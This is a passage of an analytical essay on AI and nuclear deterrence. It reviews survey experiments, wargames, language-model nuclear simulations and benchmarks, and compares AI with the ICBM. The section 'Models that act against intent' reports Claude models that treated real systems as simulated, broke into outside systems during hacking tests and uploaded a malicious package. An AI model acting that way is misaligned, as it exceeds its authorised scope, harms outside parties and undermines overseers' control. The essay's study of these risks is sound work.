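The first experiment, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the British public. Respondents put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when the launch was automated than when Putin would decide, and the chance of an accidental launch 13 points higher. Automation also raised the share who strongly opposed crossing the line from 11% to 20%. A second experiment, in February 2024, gave about 1,060 other people softer wording that no longer said a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. The automated threat was again more credible, but its extra effect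 on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

The third experiment, in October 2024, used 117 Members of Parliament (MPs), each of whom read all three versions.

| MPs' average answers | Vague threat | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
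| Reluctance to cross the line, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of an accidental launch | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

MPs found the automated threat no more believable than the ordinary one, and no more likely to cause an accident. But when the seven-point scale is reduced to support or no support, they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line, which is roughly ten MPs out of 117. On the full scale, automation reduced their support by 0.18 of a point, with a p-value of about 0.04. Since Schwartz and Horowitz compared three outcomes, one result at that level is fairly weak evidence. Simply making the nuclear threat explicit moved MPs about twice as far.

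In their August 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects of 9 to 13 points "meaningful but modest". They suggest two reasons why MPs might back down without finding the threat more credible. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, because the technology is unfamiliar and nobody can bargain with a computer. Or they may have expected voters to forgive them more readily for giving way to a machine. The first explanation works only if MPs dislike not knowing the odds, because someone who weighed only the expected damage would treat a well-founded estimate of 39% and a rough guess of 39% alike. Both explanations are reasonable guesses made after the result. Under the theory being tested, automation works by making threats more believable, but it did not have that effect on MPs, the participants closest to real decisions.

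The public is usually a good stand-in for politicians. In 162 paired experiments that the political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected, the two groups reacted in the same direction more than 98% of the time. But other researchers have found larger gaps on nuclear questions, and the difference between the MPs and the public here is a reason to trust the MPs' answers more than those from the larger public samples.

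The scenario also skips the hardest part of making such a threat, which is convincing rivals that the system is on, by telling readers that British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed it. A real government would face rivals who know that leaders hate giving up control. It couldn't safely share the source code as proof, and it would have a reason to bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a reasonable chance that the system exists may be enough to worry a target. That is plausible, but doubt would still shrink an already small effect. If MPs gave the claim a one in three chance of being true and reacted in proportion, the nine-point effect would fall to three points.

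### Trusting a machine's advice

Most plans for AI in nuclear systems involve advice or warning, where automation bias matters more than credibility. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to identify aircraft with the help of a human or AI adviser. Descriptions of the adviser made it seem highly competent to some respondents and less competent to others.

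Respondents who knew least about AI were slightly too reluctant to rely on it. Those who knew a little more showed automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overrate how much they know. Respondents' reliance also depended on how difficult the task was, how much they trusted AI in general and how competent the adviser was said to be.

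The worry for nuclear warning is that a short course on AI could turn an officer's mild distrust into overconfidence. The experiment can't establish that, because participants already had their knowledge of AI, and those who knew a lot may have differed in other ways, such as education. It also compared different people at one point in time, so its results only loosely support the view in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that automation bias may fall as militaries gain experience.

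Horowitz and Kahn defend using the general public because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and they see no reason to expect those personnel to do it differently from the public. This argument is less convincing for missile-warning officers, who have specialist training and far more to lose from a mistake. The experiment also did not test how people decide whether an attack is real when they have only four minutes.

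### Playing against a rival with AI

*Algorithmic Stability* describes two tabletop games that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran in early 2023. The 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security, led a state defending an ally against a nuclear rival. One group received an intelligence estimate of the rival's AI capabilities. The other group knew that the rival had AI but not how the rival used it. The organisers had scripted the rival's moves without telling the players. The moves escalated from a diplomatic crisis to limited strikes and then to conventional attacks on the players' early-warning radars and bomber bases.

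The two groups didn't differ significantly in how they mixed diplomacy, economic pressure and force, which parts of the rival's military network they attacked, or how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation. In the last round, however, players who didn't know the rival's capabilities chose heavier conventional strikes, which they called "escalating to de-escalate". CSIS takes the groups' overall similarity as evidence that AI isn't inherently escalatory.

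That conclusion goes too far, because the rival had AI in both groups. The game tested the effect of knowing about the rival's AI, and CSIS lists a version in which the rival has none as future research. With about 15 players in each group, the game had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in how often the groups made a choice only if the gap was at least as large as 25% against 75%. The one significant result is also uncertain, because CSIS reports at least six comparisons. Six independent comparisons would have about a one in four chance of producing a false positive even if nothing differed.

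Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a much larger game, with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong nuclear rival. Some teams had a cyber exploit, a secret way into the rival's NC3. Some learned that their own NC3 was vulnerable to such an exploit, some were in both situations, and a control group was in neither.

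The games gave no sign that such a weakness created an immediate incentive to strike early, although many strategists expect it to. The exploit was more dangerous, because teams that had one became overconfident and planned more aggressive counterforce campaigns. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the teams with an exploit launched a nuclear attack, or about three to six teams in each condition if the teams were evenly divided. Teams with a weakness tended to protect themselves by letting lower-level commanders launch or by relying on automation. This eased the pressure to strike first but made an accidental launch more likely. The reasoning is similar to that behind Perimeter.

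No team in this game had AI, but a program that appeared to have found all of an enemy's missiles would tempt leaders in much the same way as the exploit. If the result carries over, a state's confidence in its own AI is more dangerous than its fear of a rival's. In the CSIS game, ignorance of the rival's AI was associated with heavier strikes. The two results are compatible, although they seem to point in opposite directions, because a state in a real crisis could easily be confident in its own AI while knowing little about its rival's.

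For *Emerging technology and nuclear security*, Onderco and Zutt surveyed 85 experts and interviewed 14 decision-makers. They concluded that emerging technologies destabilise deterrence by increasing nuclear risk. A large majority of the experts thought that technologies such as AI make inadvertent escalation more likely. Onderco and Zutt presented their findings in October 2020, according to *Emerging Technology and Nuclear Security*, a summary by VCDNP, a disarmament centre in Vienna. That was two years before ChatGPT, so the experts weren't judging systems like today's. Their answers are good evidence of what specialists feared. A common version of that fear is that vulnerability leads to first strikes, but Schneider and colleagues' players didn't react that way.

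### Language models as national leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had three language models lead rival nuclear powers, with no human players. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose from 30 options, described in words, that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and notified only that model. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games.

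In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. Claude used them in 86% of its appearances, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused the other two by raising GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to the maximum. No model picked any of the eight options that involved conceding something. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks.

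GPT-5.2's results differed sharply between games with and without a deadline. Without one, it used nuclear weapons in one of six appearances and lost to both of the other models. With one, it used them every time and won six out of eight. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one test may be aggressive in another. As Payne notes, only some scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios could have caused the difference.

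The 95% figure is weaker evidence of the models' attitude to nuclear weapons than it seems. Every game had a winner, even those that ended in all-out nuclear war, whereas the real leaders of two devastated countries would not think either had won. In some scenarios, models were told that their opportunity might not come again, and one of the two leaders they could play had a reputation for taking risks. Many of their choices therefore look like competent play in a game that rewards aggression. Payne argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning.

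### Counting nuclear choices

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models with single questions instead of whole games. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

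In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. The share of responses with either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

The rate of under 2% comes from one-off questions, whereas Payne's 95% is the share of whole games that included a nuclear attack. Those games averaged about 16 turns, with both players choosing each turn, or about 31 choices in all. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, 47% of such games would include one. A rate of about 9% per choice would be enough to produce Payne's 95%. The gap between 2% and 9% is easier to explain, since positions in a long game get worse, nuclear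 attacks invite retaliation and some games had deadlines. A low rate of dangerous advice in one-off questions is therefore little reassurance if officers would consult a model many times during a crisis.

The models' answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would see a confident recommendation and might not learn that a second try would have produced the opposite. Consistency does not guarantee caution, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

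The models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this difference bias, because some states really do plan to threaten nuclear use earlier than others. The models' responses sometimes mentioned such policies, for example China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

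A multiple-choice question leaves out much of what an adviser might suggest, such as consulting an ally or requesting more information. When the team added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19% of their escalation answers. The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether choosing a nuclear option 8% or 23% of the time is high.

### Models compared with human experts

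In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait. The game had no nuclear options. The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then responded after it misfired and caused casualties on Chinese militia boats. Three OpenAI models played the same game, each simulating a whole team.

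GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The researchers counted a match when they found no statistically significant difference, but the rates could still differ. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, an action chosen by half of the experts and about 70% of the simulated teams could easily count as a match. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely than the experts to use the AI weapon for automated targeting.

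The simulated teams were least lifelike in their discussions. Lamparth and colleagues describe a "farcical harmony" in which players hardly disagreed. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the outcome. This is a serious limitation for studying crises with models, since Petrov and Kennedy mattered because they didn't do what everyone around them might have done.

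Lamparth and colleagues also recall that when the US military tried replacing human wargame players with computer models, long before language models existed, the play became more "rational" and included more nuclear use. None of the language-model results can be assumed to last, because companies replace their models within months. The version of Claude in Payne's tournament was the most consistent escalator, while the next version was among the least forceful in Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios. The difference could come from the model, the questions or both, and neither study can separate them.

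### Would any state let a model decide?

Critics such as P. W. Singer, who writes about technology and war, object that these studies test a situation no government would allow. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), Singer argues that leaders don't hand over the most important decision of their lives, and that dictators are even less likely to do so. He adds that militaries want AI for fast conventional wars with thousands of moving targets, while nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 published Chinese military requests for AI projects found none about nuclear decisions.

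Singer is probably right on the narrow point, and Payne agrees that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. Schwartz and Horowitz also think that most leaders are unlikely to automate a launch, but they worry about exceptions, such as a state that is losing a conventional war or one that shares the fear that led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter. The Chinese procurement evidence is also weaker than it looks, because a military is unlikely to advertise its most secret nuclear projects.

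The objection matters less for models that advise. Singer thinks leaders wouldn't blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgement, but, as Shanahan points out, they may not know a model was involved. Jensen and colleagues present their benchmark as evidence about this kind of influence, but their study shows what models recommend, and Horowitz and Kahn's shows how people treat a simple adviser. Neither study recorded what an experienced official did in a nuclear crisis with a language model. The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* calls for more experimental wargames with human–machine teams, which would fill this gap.

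Players in such games would still not face the consequences of starting a nuclear war. Real leaders would, which might make them more cautious, or too frightened and exhausted to reason as calmly as the players did. Games can still be absorbing. Schneider and colleagues quote Schelling recalling some that players came to see as something that could be real, and teams that argue for hours probably behave more naturally than people answering a survey. Comparisons between groups in the same game are safer to rely on than the absolute rates, as long as fear doesn't also change how people respond to the technology.

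### Politics and hardware in the results

Several of these results fit Talmadge's historical finding that politics usually drives escalation more than technology does. Lamparth and colleagues varied both politics and technology in the same game. The human teams' choices depended on whether China was trying to escalate or to preserve the status quo, but not detectably on the AI weapon's accuracy or the crew's training. With only 48 teams, the study could have missed a modest effect of accuracy. Among Schwartz and Horowitz's MPs, what Putin threatened had more influence than the technology behind the threat.

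Results from language models also seem to support the view that resolve matters more than weapons. In the games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 had more nuclear weapons than its opponents but lost to both because they predicted it would hold back. In the benchmark, changing the country had a larger effect on the rate of nuclear choices than adding sentences about a nuclear strike, which raised the rate by at most eight points. These results aren't independent support, because the models learned from the same books and articles on strategy that scholars use to argue for this view.

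The main evidence that technology can itself increase risk-taking comes from a wargame by Schneider and colleagues. Every team faced the same dispute, but giving some teams secret access to the enemy's command system led them to plan riskier attacks. This doesn't contradict Talmadge, because every team was already in a dispute. But it suggests that once a crisis begins, leaders' beliefs about what their technology can do may strongly affect how far they escalate.

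## How AI differs from the ICBM

Treating AI as a seventh technology shock required a guess about how much it differs from the other six, expressed as an extra spread of 0.8. People who defend a large figure, or who think the past is no guide at all, have to name features of AI that the ICBM lacked, and they usually name about seven. Some of these features leave the old routes to a crisis in place and only make the strength of each route harder to predict. Others could reverse an effect the missile had or cause harm in a way no missile could.

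### What leaders see and judge

An ICBM changes what an enemy can do to a state, while AI in early warning or decision support changes what the state's leaders believe is happening. In the example of rivals A and B, AI changes A's estimate of whether B is about to attack but not A's threshold for striking first.

*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a hopeful commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, suggests that AI will be most useful for laying out many possible paths of escalation, with the losses and risks each could bring, and less useful for predicting an attack. It cites computers and radar as precedents, noting that radar changed how air forces fought as well as how they detected aircraft. But the quality of AI's analysis would depend on the past cases it draws on, and Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, points out that governments probably still keep many close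 calls secret. A program that learned from the public record would have an incomplete sample, and its users might not know how much was missing.

An enemy can also use AI from outside the system. Shanahan gives the example of fake audio or video of a leader making a statement during a crisis. Khrushchev had the same aim when he misled American leaders with a few boasts about his missiles, but such fakes are now cheap to make and could arrive during a four-minute decision.

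None of the six shocks worked mainly by changing what leaders believed about an attack in progress. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* groups artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks, with earlier information technologies rather than nuclear weapons. That seems right even for today's systems when they are used for warning and advice. The ICBM could only cut decision time, but AI could also add to it, so AI's effect could be the opposite of the ICBM's.

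### Entry through conventional forces

An ICBM belongs to a nuclear force and has one purpose, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Kahn and Horowitz give this generality as their main reason for thinking AI fundamentally unlike nuclear technology. Armed forces will use AI for thousands of ordinary tasks, and some of the results will reach nuclear planners. In December 2025 the Pentagon unveiled GenAI.mil, a platform of AI tools for its employees, according to an article in Foreign Affairs.

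Shanahan emphasizes this route most. He fears that errors could compound, as when one model's mistaken output becomes another model's input. Suppose an assessment of an enemy's intentions draws on 20 reports, and each has an independent 2% chance of containing an error that a model introduced and nobody noticed. The chance that at least one report is wrong is about 33%. Most such errors would be harmless, and human analysts make mistakes too. Shanahan grants that some of the effects may not differ much from those before AI. But he adds that no existing simulation can capture all of nuclear command and control in a real crisis, so exercises would miss some harmful combinations of errors. He wants intelligence staff to disclose any use of generative AI in work that supports nuclear options, which would at least help leaders know where to look for errors.

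Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a different way AI could undermine deterrence. Militaries want AI partly so that they can fight at "machine speed". Leaders may then fear losing a conventional war before they have time to consider nuclear weapons, and so adopt launch on warning or give local commanders advance authority to fire. Horowitz also gives the counter-argument that war plans already assume nuclear use would come when things are going badly and time is short, so a faster defeat need not undermine deterrence. This is less reassuring where nuclear and conventional forces share networks, because an attack on one force's networks is then also an attack on the other's.

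Battlefield nuclear weapons, which ordinary army units had, are the nearest past counterpart. Fear of a quick Soviet victory pushed NATO towards using them early. In the late 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower authorised some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. So the pressure that Horowitz describes existed before AI, and AI would probably strengthen it.

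AI's lack of a starting date has less precedent. Hundreds of offices are adopting it gradually, so it hardly counts as a shock under the definition used for the other six changes. That makes its effect harder to measure, even where the effect is of a kind seen before.

### A capability that satellites can't see

Satellites could count Soviet launch sites, but MIRV warheads were harder to count because, from above, a missile with one warhead looks much like a missile with ten. The SALT agreement of 1972 therefore limited launchers instead. SALT II, which the two sides signed in 1979 but the United States never ratified, counted each missile as carrying the largest number of warheads in any test of its type. The START treaty of 1991 let each side inspect a sample of the other's missiles to check their warhead counts.

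The 1979 rule worked because a state can't rely on a missile with several warheads until it has flown one, and the other side could watch the flights by radar. The rule gave an upper limit on the number of warheads, though not the true number. Software offers no such limit, because a program that picks out missile launchers in radar images can run on ordinary servers, and its owner can test it indoors on stored pictures. Horowitz notes that outsiders also can't directly observe how autonomous a system is.

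*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of nuclear verification that people who borrow from nuclear history often blur. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks inside a country that nobody has diverted civilian nuclear material to weapons. Arms control treaties let states check each other's compliance with negotiated limits, sometimes by intrusive inspection and sometimes entirely from a distance.

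Proposals for verifying limits on AI usually copy the IAEA and apply its methods to computing power. That might work for the data centres that train the largest models, but a small tracking program would go undetected. Even a good detector is not enough without political agreement. Talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests stalled in 1963 because the United States asked for seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. Daley (2026) begins his warnings about AI in *Proving the Negative* with that dispute, and Panda and McKeon likewise think the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political.

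Secrecy is also more useful for AI than it was for the ICBM, because a state that demonstrates how its software finds launchers shows its rival how to avoid detection, while parading a missile reveals nothing comparable. The closest precedent is the American tracking of Soviet submarines, which the US Navy had good reason to keep secret.

Panda and McKeon argue that this kind of uncertainty pushes governments to plan for the worst, as the missile gap did. Satellites ended the missile gap, but nothing comparable is in prospect for software, so the range of possible effects should be wider and stay wide for longer.

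### Improvement after fielding

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, tracks a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks the model completes 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that the horizon on its mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The horizon was about one hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks.

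Earlier weapons also improved after their introduction, but they took decades to do so. Submarine missiles took 30 years, from Polaris to Trident D-5, to become accurate enough to threaten silos. Each step required new hardware that intelligence agencies could look for.

METR's figure doesn't transfer directly to nuclear uses. Better programming won't make a quiet submarine louder, and militaries test critical systems slowly, so the AI a warning officer uses may be years behind the best one. The speed of AI progress matters more for judging a rival, because an intelligence report about software may be badly out of date after a year, while one about a missile is still roughly true.

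Forecasters in 1957 expected ICBMs much too early, but forecasts of AI have also erred in the other direction. In a 2017 survey that Horowitz cites, the average AI researcher expected AI to take about 45 years to do mathematical research by itself, with answers ranging from about 15 years to almost 85. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and other Fields Medal winners accepted that AI can now solve major problems. Solving problems is only part of research, but AI reached this point sooner than the low end of that range.

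Horowitz sees the greatest risk in AI that improves at a moderate speed, because a program may then be impressive enough to deploy but still have serious faults. If AI improves quickly, he argues, nuclear systems may get reliable software before many accidents can happen. If it improves slowly, militaries will decide it isn't ready and won't use it. The speed of progress is therefore a poor guide to whether AI will strengthen or weaken deterrence. Faster progress mostly widens the range of possible outcomes and gives a rival less time to respond, whereas the United States had several years after 1957 to build silos and submarines.

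### No real attack to test on

Nobody could test any of the six shocks in a nuclear war, so AI is not different in this respect, although people often say it is. The United States never fired a salvo of missiles at Soviet silos, and NATO never tried flexible response in a war.

Tests reveal less about how an AI system will perform in war than about how an ICBM will. Engineers can fire an unarmed ICBM across the Pacific, and the same physics will govern it in a war. A machine-learning program can pass every test and then fail because of a change that its engineers would consider trivial, as the Air Force's missile detector did when the missiles appeared at a new angle. Language models also fail in their own ways, such as by hallucinating, or producing plausible falsehoods. The *Foreign Affairs* article on GenAI.mil argues that humans must control early warning until engineers can prevent such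 errors.

Specialists disagree about how bad this is partly because they disagree about the past. According to the sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory from the 1980s, accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning one failure quickly sets off the next. Horowitz points out that someone who thinks luck prevented an accidental nuclear war should regard almost any added complexity as dangerous. Someone who credits training and planning, an explanation that also fits the Cold War record, can expect the same methods to keep AI under control.

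Unfamiliar failures widen the range of possible performance mostly toward worse results, because a program that performs well on ordinary days but fails badly on a rare one will look better in tests than it is.

### Private development

Private companies built American ICBMs for the government, which was the only customer, wrote the specification and decided where the missiles went. AI companies, by contrast, design their models for the public and largely decide when to release them. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) likens the heads of these companies to the American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. It quotes two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to the public release of a powerful tool that users can keep improving.

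Civilian nuclear power is a closer match to AI than nuclear weapons are. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private firms into the industry under a single federal regulator, and de La Bruyère (2025) credits that framework with keeping the United States in the lead safely for generations. AI has no such regulator, but governments can still restrict it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Such controls seem unlikely to last. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, says that controls on software and data have historically worked far less well than controls on physical goods.

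Private development matters for deterrence mainly because it may shorten technical leads. The Soviet Union fielded its first MIRVed ICBMs about five years after the United States did. A lead that rests on a commercial AI model could disappear as soon as a competitor matches the model or someone steals a copy. That would strengthen deterrence if both rivals ended up with better warning systems, and weaken it if both became better at finding each other's launchers. Private development therefore makes AI's effect on deterrence harder to predict, but not more likely to be good or bad.

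### Models that act against intent

A missile can malfunction, but an AI model can also find its own unintended way to complete a task. Some models have now done so outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during tests of their hacking skills. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

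Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning not what the models' designers intended, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. Daalder writes in *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* that Anthropic discovered the first three only when it checked its logs, after OpenAI disclosed a similar break-in by one of its own agents. Google and Meta also reported incidents.

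The Claude models treated real systems as a simulation. NORAD made the reverse mistake in 1979, when a simulation looked like a real attack for a few minutes. Either error would be serious in a nuclear setting, and a model that had practised in thousands of simulated wars would have some reason to mistake a real one for another exercise. Officers in 1979 discovered their error by checking the raw sensor readings, while the models in 2026 had similar evidence but gave it too little weight.

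These incidents are still weak evidence about nuclear systems. They happened in tests that invited the models to attack something, and there is no public sign that any state lets such agents act inside its NC3. A program that only labels heat sources cannot search for another route to its goal.

The nearest past counterpart to an AI agent that exceeds its instructions is an officer who exceeds his orders. Nuclear forces guard against that with locks and with rules requiring two people to act together. If each of two officers has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly turning a key, the chance that both do so is 1 in a million. Two copies of the same model given the same data may make the same error, so the chance that both fail could be close to 1 in 1,000. Shanahan had warned a year before Anthropic's assessment that it would be much harder to enforce what AI agents must not do than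 to direct them towards a task. This problem is a difference in kind, but only for AI systems that can act. No delivery system raised it, so the six shocks provide no estimate of how often it would occur.

### Overconfidence, distrust and calibration

Many of these differences matter only to the extent that people trust the software too much or too little. Horowitz's 2026 theory centres on this gap between how well a technology works and how well its users think it works. He expects the relationship between the two to go through three stages.

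At first, enthusiasm for AI exceeds its performance. Militaries may then rely on algorithms they should be checking, or take chances in a crisis because they believe AI has located the enemy's weapons. Horowitz thinks the danger to strategic stability is greatest at this stage. Accidents and disappointments then reduce trust, even as the technology improves. This creates a trust gap, in which users ignore a machine that is right. In a warning centre, officers could disregard software that correctly identifies an alarm as false. With enough experience, users reach calibration, where their expectations match the technology's actual performance.

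Experimental evidence supports the overconfident stage. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people a monitoring task, some of them with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. As evidence of the trust gap, Horowitz cites a survey in which soldiers who needed air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones with identical capabilities. He adds that a small trust gap might be useful in missile warning, because an officer who slightly doubts a good system is less likely to believe it when it fails.

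Horowitz presents the stages as a simplified model. MP3 and DVD players improved steadily without going through such a cycle, and an early accident can turn a military against a technology altogether. A more serious difficulty for nuclear warning is that calibration needs feedback. Suppose a system produces one alarm a month that officers can check, and it handles them all correctly. After a year, its error rate could still be as high as 22% at the 95% confidence level. After ten years, that limit falls to about 2.5%. But if the military installs a substantially new version every year, the count restarts each time and the limit never falls below 22%. Rapid improvement may therefore keep users in the early stages of Horowitz's cycle, even though each version is better than the last.

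Careful testing on recorded launches would supply many more examples, and experience with one version of the system is some guide to how the next will perform. But neither helps much with the rare event the system was built for.

### Second-strike confidence, past and present

Horowitz also predicts that states unsure of their second-strike capability will be more tempted to automate. ChinaTalk's discussion with Vaddi and McGuire reached a similar conclusion, that the United States doesn't need an automated nuclear chain of command but Russia does.

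Confidence in a second strike also shaped how states responded to past shocks. The ICBM led to SAC's bomber alerts, the threat to the Minuteman silos led to the launch-under-attack option, and Soviet fear of a strike on the leadership led to Perimeter. In each case, a state that doubted its ability to retaliate accepted a higher risk of accident. In Schneider and colleagues' wargame, the teams with a weakness in their command system did the same.

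Some cases fit this argument poorly. The United States kept its launch-under-attack option even though its submarines were secure. The Soviet Union left most of its early missiles in the open for years and, as far as anyone knows, took no drastic action because of it. Horowitz claims only that confidence matters when all else is equal, and these cases show that money, habit and bureaucratic preference often weren't equal.

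The variable has two further problems as a guide to AI. First, it measures a state's confidence, which can differ from its actual security. Soviet leaders often didn't know how well the Americans were tracking their submarines, and a state in that position would feel no need to automate despite being vulnerable. Second, AI can change that confidence. If one state's software appears to find its rival's launchers, the rival loses confidence and has a new reason to automate its own forces. Horowitz starts from states' confidence before AI affects it, so he would need to add this feedback loop.

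Horowitz also expects autocracies to take more risks, because their leaders distrust their own soldiers. An algorithm can't refuse an order, and removing the people between the ruler and the weapons makes a mutiny less likely. Singer objects that dictators are especially unlikely to hand over such a decision. This doesn't fully answer Horowitz, because a dictator could keep the decision and still automate the jobs of everyone below him, including any officer who, like Petrov in 1983, might recognize a false alarm.

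The theory does make past shocks useful again for predicting which states will adopt dangerous uses of AI, and roughly when. But the history of missiles does not help predict how often the software will fail once a state has adopted such a use.

### Whether deterrence theory still applies

James Johnson goes further in *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2020), arguing that existing theories of deterrence "are not applicable" in the age of AI. He gives three conditions for deterrence. Both sides must be rational enough for threats to influence them, the state being deterred must believe that the other has the means and the will to act, and it must understand the threat. Johnson thinks intelligent machines disrupt all three, because they speed up decisions, make behaviour harder to read and bring non-human agents into a contest between human minds.

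Johnson's analysis supports a narrower claim. He uses the three conditions to work out where AI could make deterrence fail, which applies the theory and doesn't refute it. He also admits that the debate is largely speculative, since nobody has seen AI at work in a real nuclear crisis. He tentatively concludes that, other things equal, more automation and less human decision-making would raise the risk of inadvertent escalation.

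Zatsepina focuses on what each state means by deterrence. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought nuclear weapons promoted peace because anyone could make the "easy calculations" of what one country could do to another. Zatsepina replies that these calculations aren't the same everywhere. In Russian doctrine, "strategic deterrence" is a continuous effort, in peace and war, that combines military and non-military pressure and includes deliberate ambiguity. If Russian and Western software each reflected its own side's assumptions, one side's software could classify the other's warning as preparation for an attack, even if neither system malfunctioned.

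Zatsepina relies on a close reading of Russian doctrine and statements, and she makes no claim about what Russia has installed. The misunderstanding she describes is older than AI, as the disputes over missile defence and the SS-20 showed, but AI could make such misreadings faster and harder to notice. She considers hopeful cases, such as software that helps leaders imagine a rival's motives, but argues that they depend on transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, which nuclear rivals seldom have. This is a fair objection to joint systems, but it doesn't apply to a state that improves its own warning systems for its own use.

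Kroenig (2021) argues against the whole approach in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, saying that technology rarely transforms states and that they mostly use it to pursue aims they already had.

He expects the United States and its allies to use AI to defend an international order that suits them. Russia and China want to revise that order, so he thinks the main danger is that they start a regional war with the help of new weapons and it escalates. He cites a dataset in which Moscow began 13 of the 17 Cold War crises between the Soviet Union and its nuclear-armed opponents. If each side had been equally likely to start each crisis, Moscow would have started 13 or more only about 2% of the time, so the imbalance is probably real. However, the dataset doesn't show what any technology contributed to the crises.

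Kroenig also disputes the idea that leaders who fear losing their weapons will fire them. He calls this a false dilemma, because leaders have many choices between suffering a disarming strike and launching one. The wargame in which vulnerable teams delegated authority instead of attacking first supports his view. Talmadge's historical work does too, at least for deliberate escalation.

Kroenig's argument is much weaker for accidents. A false alarm is as dangerous in a state that accepts the international order as in one that wants to change it. A rival's generals also don't base their plans on American good intentions. If US software seemed able to find China's launchers, Beijing would have to respond whether or not Washington meant to use it. Kroenig and Johnson are partly addressing different questions, since Kroenig mainly explains why leaders choose war and Johnson how they might start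 one by accident.

### The limits of the nuclear analogy

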